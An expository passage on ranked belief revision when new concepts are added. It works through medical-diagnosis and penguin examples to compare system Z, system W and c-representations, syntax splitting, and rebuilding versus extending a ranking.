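These cases suggest two things to check before carrying over the old ranks. The first is whether the discovery itself carried evidence. A doctor who finds dengue in a medical dictionary learns only that the disease exists, but one whose colleague asks, "Have you considered dengue?" also learns that the colleague thought it worth asking about this patient. The second is whether old evidence has become relevant for the first time, as the owner's simple-mindedness did for the film. Either way, the doctor can extend the ranking and then apply the evidence, counting it only once.

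The other check is whether an old belief depended on the old list being complete. In the doctor's table, a cold with a rash has rank 3 and flu with a rash has rank 2. If these ranks reflect how common each illness is and how often it causes a rash, adding dengue doesn't affect the difference between them, so the doctor can keep that difference.

A nurse who sorts patients only into "flu" and "not flu" may be in a different position. She sees a rash and gives "not flu" rank 3, because she cannot think of anything other than flu that would cause one. When she hears of dengue, she splits "not flu" into "dengue" and "neither". The table assumes that no patient has both diseases.

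| | Before | Old rank kept | Reassessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dengue | 3 (all of "not flu") | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | – | 3 | 3 |

Under the conservative rule for refinement, neither part of "not flu" can have a rank below 3. But she chose that rank because she knew of no other cause, and now she knows of one. Following Pettigrew's test, she should ask what rank she would have given "not flu" if dengue had been on her list when she saw the rash. If the answer is 1, she still believes the patient has flu, but with firmness 1 instead of 3.

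The change matters if a flu test then comes back negative with an impact of 2. If she had kept the old rank, flu would rise to 2 while the alternatives stayed at 3, and she would still believe the diagnosis was flu. With the reassessed ranks, dengue becomes the most plausible diagnosis, one rank ahead of flu.

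## Rebuilding the ranking from conditional rules

When the nurse heard of dengue, she had to ask what rank she would have given "not flu" if she had considered dengue from the start. An agent can answer such questions systematically if it keeps a list of conditional beliefs of the form "if A, then normally B", which computer scientists call a conditional belief base. When the agent learns a new term, it adds rules that use the term and computes a new ranking from the whole list instead of adjusting the old ranking.

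### When a ranking accepts a rule

A possibility verifies "if A, then normally B" if A and B are both true in it, and falsifies the rule if A is true and B is false. If A is false, the rule does not apply. A ranking accepts the rule when

κ(A and B) < κ(A and not-B).

This is the same as believing B when supposing A, so the doctor's original table accepts "if there is a rash, it is normally flu". A plain belief, such as "normally, the patient has a cold", is a rule whose condition always holds.

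Many rankings can accept the same list of conditional rules, so the agent needs a method for choosing one. Kern-Isberner, Beierle and Brewka (2020) set two minimum conditions in *Syntax Splitting = Relevance + Independence*. The agent must infer every rule on the list, and from an empty list it must infer only what follows logically.

### System Z and c-representations

The standard example has three rules:

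- Birds normally fly.
- Penguins are normally birds.
- Penguins normally do not fly.

Judea Pearl's system Z (1990) sorts rules into stages, with rules for more exceptional cases in later stages. Komo and Beierle (2020), in *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds*, describe the procedure, which comes to this:

1. Find every rule that some possibility verifies without falsifying any rule on the list. These rules form stage 0.
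2. Set them aside and repeat the search with the remaining rules to get stage 1, and so on.
3. Give rank 0 to each possibility that falsifies no rule. Give every other possibility 1 plus the highest stage among the rules it falsifies.

"Birds fly" belongs to stage 0, because a flying bird that is not a penguin falsifies none of the rules. The two penguin rules belong to stage 1, because a penguin that obeys both is a bird that does not fly, which falsifies "birds fly". If at any stage rules remain but none can be set aside, the list is inconsistent and no ranking accepts all of it.

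Gabriele Kern-Isberner's c-representations add up penalties instead. Each rule i has an impact ηᵢ, and the rank of a possibility is the sum of the impacts of the rules it falsifies. The impacts have to be large enough for the ranking to accept every rule. Among the possibilities that verify rule i, let vᵢ be the lowest total impact of the other rules they falsify. Let fᵢ be the corresponding total among the possibilities that falsify rule i. Then

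ηᵢ > vᵢ − fᵢ.

For "birds fly", both totals are 0, so η₁ must be at least 1. The penguin rules require η₂ > min{η₁, η₃} and η₃ > min{η₁, η₂}. The smallest solution is η₁ = 1, η₂ = 2 and η₃ = 2.

| | Rules falsified | System Z | c-representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying bird, not a penguin | None | 0 | 0 |
| Flightless bird, not a penguin | Birds fly | 1 | 1 |
| Flightless penguin, a bird | Birds fly | 1 | 1 |
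| Flying penguin, a bird | Penguins do not fly | 2 | 2 |
| Flightless penguin, not a bird | Penguins are birds | 2 | 2 |
| Flying penguin, not a bird | Both penguin rules | 2 | 4 |
| Neither a bird nor a penguin | None | 0 | 0 |

The two rankings differ only for flying penguins that are not birds. System Z ranks a possibility only by the highest-stage rule it falsifies, so falsifying a second rule at the same stage does not change its rank.

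### Adding wings

The agent now adds "has wings" to its vocabulary, along with the rule that birds normally have wings. System Z puts the new rule in stage 0. The c-representation gives it an impact of 1 and leaves the other impacts unchanged.

| | System Z: wings | System Z: no wings | c-representation: wings | c-representation: no wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying bird, not a penguin | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
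| Flightless bird, not a penguin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flightless penguin, a bird | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flying penguin, a bird | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Flightless penguin, not a bird | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flying penguin, not a bird | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Neither a bird nor a penguin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In each method, the lower number in every pair is the old rank, so both rankings obey the conservative rule for splitting a possibility. They differ in how they treat the new distinction. Under system Z, the most plausible penguins have rank 1 with or without wings, so the agent has no opinion about whether penguins have wings. This is because a flightless penguin already falsifies one stage 0 rule, and falsifying another does not raise its rank. Researchers call this the drowning problem. In the c-representation, the most plausible penguins have rank 1 with wings and rank 2 without, so the agent infers that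 penguins have wings, although no rule on the list mentions penguins' wings.

The c-representation's answer seems better, but the rules do not determine its numbers uniquely. Impacts of 5, 6, 9 and 3 would also satisfy the inequalities, and *Inductive Reasoning, Conditionals, and Belief Dynamics* (Kern-Isberner and Spohn, 2024) notes that even the smallest impacts are not always unique. A cautious agent can limit itself to inferences that hold in every c-representation, but it then has to solve a complex constraint problem.

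Komo and Beierle propose system W as an easier alternative. It keeps the stages of system Z but compares which rules two possibilities falsify. At the highest stage where they differ, one possibility is more plausible if it falsifies only some of the rules that the other does. A winged flightless penguin falsifies "birds fly", and a wingless one also falsifies "birds have wings", so the winged one is more plausible. System W is as easy to compute as system Z. In general, though, no ranking function reproduces its comparisons, so an agent using it would have no ranks for Spohn's rule to apply to.

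Researchers are still developing both older methods. *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (2026) encodes the ranking algorithm for rational closure, which coincides with system Z, as a logic program and proves the encoding correct. *Semantic Bridges Between First Order c-Representations and Cost-Based Semantics* (2025) extends c-representations to description logic, a language for classes and the individuals in them. There, the penalty depends on how many times a possibility violates a rule. If the rule is that birds have wings, a possibility with two wingless birds gets a larger penalty than a possibility with one.

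### When the old ranks survive

The old ranks stayed the same when the agent added the wings rule because it could fill in every old possibility without falsifying the new rule, by giving everything wings. Whenever this is possible, each old rule keeps its stage in system Z, and its old impact still satisfies the inequality for c-representations. The most plausible version of each old possibility then falsifies exactly the same rules as before.

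The film example shows what happens when it is not possible. Suppose you have no opinion about whether the cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy. You then consider how difficult the language is and add two rules, "the film normally has easy language" and "if the language is easy, the film is normally a thriller". Every comedy falsifies one of these rules, the first if its language is difficult and the second if it is easy. Under both methods, "comedy" therefore rises from rank 0 to rank 1, and you come to believe that the film is a thriller. The conservative rule forbids this change, but rebuilding the ranking produces it without a separate step of learning that the language is easy.

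However, if the old list had included "the film is normally a comedy", the three rules would be inconsistent. You would have to drop or qualify one of them before computing a ranking, and neither method determines which one.

### Unrelated vocabulary

If new rules are consistent and share no terms with the old ones, they cannot change the old ranks. This is part of a broader requirement called syntax splitting, which Rohit Parikh introduced for belief revision in 1999. Kern-Isberner and colleagues apply it to conditional rules and divide it into two conditions for a list made up of two groups of rules with no terms in common.

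- **Relevance:** the agent's inferences in one group's vocabulary depend only on that group's rules.
- **Independence:** supposing something in the other group's vocabulary does not change those inferences.

For ranking functions, the two conditions together amount to a simple equation. If w₁ describes a possibility in the first vocabulary and w₂ describes it in the second, then

κ(w₁ and w₂) = κ₁(w₁) + κ₂(w₂),

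where κ₁ and κ₂ are the rankings computed from each group alone.

System Z satisfies relevance but not independence. Kern-Isberner and colleagues add the rule that dark objects are normally not visible at night. An agent using system Z then believes that a dark object is not visible at night, but has no opinion about whether a dark penguin is. Being a flightless bird has nothing to do with being visible in the dark, so this lack of opinion can't be defended on the grounds that a bird that is odd in one way may be odd in others, though the agent's lack of opinion about wings might be.

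The failure occurs even without conditional rules. If a doctor's list contains only "normally, there is no rash" and "normally, the lift is working", then under system Z a doctor who sees a rash no longer has an opinion about the lift. In a c-representation with an impact of 1 for each rule, a rash with a working lift has rank 1 and a rash with a broken lift has rank 2, so the doctor still believes that the lift is working. A c-representation satisfies both conditions as long as the agent gives each group the same impacts it would if the other group did not exist.

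Lists of rules rarely divide into parts that share no terms. The wings rule and the flight rules share the term "bird", so syntax splitting does not cover them. In 2023, Jesse Heyninck and colleagues proposed conditional syntax splitting, which allows shared terms. Under this requirement, once the agent knows that something is a bird, learning that it is a penguin should not affect its beliefs about wings. According to *Broadening the Applicability of Conditional Syntax Splitting* (Spiegel, Haldimann and colleagues, 2026), conditional syntax splitting gave the drowning problem its first formal definition. Earlier work had only examples. *Conditional Syntax and Semantic Splittings of Strongly and Weakly Consistent Belief Bases* (Beierle, Spiegel and colleagues) confirms that system Z does not satisfy conditional syntax splitting.

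The 2023 version had a safety condition much like the test above. It required that any possibility described in one group's terms and the shared terms could be filled in without falsifying the other group's rules. This was too strict, because it let the groups share only rules that nothing could falsify. For example, if both groups contained "animals here are normally not birds", the condition would fail, because a bird falsifies that rule whatever else is true of it. Spiegel and colleagues relax the condition so that the groups can share meaningful rules. They prove that system W, inference from all c-representations, and inference from a single suitably chosen c-representation satisfy the broader requirement.

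Whether two topics count as unrelated also depends on the vocabulary. Haldimann and Beierle's *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (2022) describes two computer programs that either both have internet access or both lack it, unless an unusual firewall setting blocks just one. Suppose the usual cases have rank 0 and the unusual ones rank 1. The two terms are not independent if each describes one program's access, but they are if one describes the first program's access and the other describes the unusual setting, even though the four possibilities and their ranks are the same. The doctor who said "malaria" and the colleague who said "tropical fever" had a similar problem, and rebuilding the ranking does not remove it.

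### The doctor's table from four rules

We can apply the same method to the doctor. Suppose the doctor's list is:

- Normally, the patient has a cold.
- Normally, there is no rash.
- If there is a rash, it is normally flu.
- If it is malaria, there is normally a rash.

The smallest positive impacts that work are 1, 1, 2 and 4. The table compares the resulting c-representation with the original ranks, then adds dengue in two ways.

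| | Original | Four rules | Dengue, no new rule | Dengue, with a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no rash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flu, no rash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malaria, no rash | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dengue, no rash | – | – | 1 | 5 |
| Cold, rash | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Flu, rash | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Malaria, rash | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dengue, rash | – | – | 4 | 4 |

Four rules recover the original order and every rank except that of malaria without a rash, which falls from 6 to 5. This difference can affect later revisions. Suppose the doctor becomes convinced that the patient has malaria and then receives a report of impact 1 against a rash. With the original ranks, the doctor still expects a rash, but with the rebuilt ones the doctor is undecided. Hahn's 2025 overview, *Equivalence and Splitting Techniques for Ranking Functions in Knowledge Representation*, covers the same issue. Two rankings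 with the same order can have different orders after the same revision, and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates do not prevent this. Which ranking best represents a given order is still an open question.

The dengue columns show both the appeal of rebuilding and its main weakness. If the doctor adds only the word "dengue", dengue without a rash gets rank 1, the same as flu. It falsifies only "normally, the patient has a cold", because the doctor has no rules about dengue. The doctor may have read that dengue is rare locally, but that has no effect until it becomes a rule. If the doctor adds "if it is dengue, there is normally a rash", dengue gets rank 4 with a rash and 5 without. These ranks come from the rules, which now treat dengue exactly like malaria. In the extension by hand, the doctor had to pick dengue's ranks, which were 3 and 5.

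So the agent needs rules about a new term when it has the least experience with it. Kern-Isberner and Spohn suggest that some of these rules might come from learning the concept. They borrow the philosopher Hilary Putnam's idea that having a concept involves knowing a stereotype. Someone who has the concept of a dog believes that dogs normally bark and have four legs, though particular dogs may not. On this view, a doctor who learns what dengue is, and not just the word, would acquire some rules along with the concept. But a stereotype is more likely to include a disease's symptoms than how common it is in a particular town.

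### Rules and evidence

Rebuilding from the list alone also discards everything the doctor has learned about this patient. If the doctor sees a rash and then rebuilds the table to include dengue, the new table again has a cold without a rash at rank 0. Adding "normally, there is a rash" to the list would not help, because it contradicts "normally, there is no rash".

Kern-Isberner and Spohn therefore separate background beliefs, which hold in general, from information about the present context. When an agent learns a new general rule that is compatible with its list, it should rebuild the background ranking from the longer list and then apply the contextual information again. After rebuilding the table with the dengue rule, the doctor accepts the rash with firmness 3. Among the cases with a rash, flu then has rank 0, a cold has rank 1, and malaria and dengue each have rank 2.

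Rebuilding and patching a ranking are both c-revisions, but they start from different rankings. In a c-revision, the agent chooses impacts for the rules so that the revised ranking accepts the rules, adds these impacts to its existing ranks, and shifts the ranks so that the lowest is 0. A c-representation is a c-revision of a ranking in which every possibility has rank 0. The form of the new information does not determine which ranking to start from, so the agent still has to choose.

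To show this, Kern-Isberner and Spohn extend the penguin list with "kiwis are birds" and "doves are birds", then give the agent two pieces of news of the same form. The first is that kiwis have no wings, which was true all along. The agent adds this rule and rebuilds its ranking, and the new ranking still accepts everything on the old list. The second is that a mysterious illness has left newborn doves almost wingless. This is a change in the world, so the agent revises its existing ranking instead. That ranking links being a bird to having wings, so the agent stops believing the listed rule that doves are birds and no longer has an opinion about whether they fly.

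The choice of starting point can also matter for probabilities. In an example that Kern-Isberner and Spohn adapt, a crime boss tosses a coin to decide whether to hire a woman, Mary, or one of two men, Peter and Paul, for a murder. An inspector gives Mary a probability of ½ and each man ¼, then learns that Peter was under arrest when the murder took place. Conditioning raises Mary to ⅔ and Paul to ⅓. If the inspector instead starts again from the coin toss and Peter's alibi, Mary and Paul get ½ each, which Kern-Isberner and Spohn consider correct. But that answer is right only if the boss would have hired Paul whenever the coin chose a man. If the boss might have picked Peter and then had no killer, the fact that a murder took place favours Mary.

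An agent who rebuilds should at least not be penalised for learning its rules in instalments. Kern-Isberner and Spohn state this as an axiom called Coherence:

κ ∗ (Δ₁ ∪ Δ₂) = (κ ∗ Δ₁) ∗ (Δ₁ ∪ Δ₂).

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are sets of rules. The axiom requires that revising by all the rules at once give the same result as revising by some of them first and then by all of them. Since the last step on both sides uses the full set, the agent has to remember the earlier rules and cannot revise by the new ones alone. The axiom holds for c-revisions if one considers the whole family of permissible results instead of a single choice of impacts.

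The main practical difference is that an agent can extend a ranking from its current ranks, which already reflect past evidence, but needs a list of the rules and a separate record of the evidence to rebuild one. Suppose that years ago the doctor gave malaria rank 4 after reading many case reports, and no longer remembers the reports or any rule drawn from them. The doctor can still extend the table to include dengue, but cannot rebuild malaria's rank.
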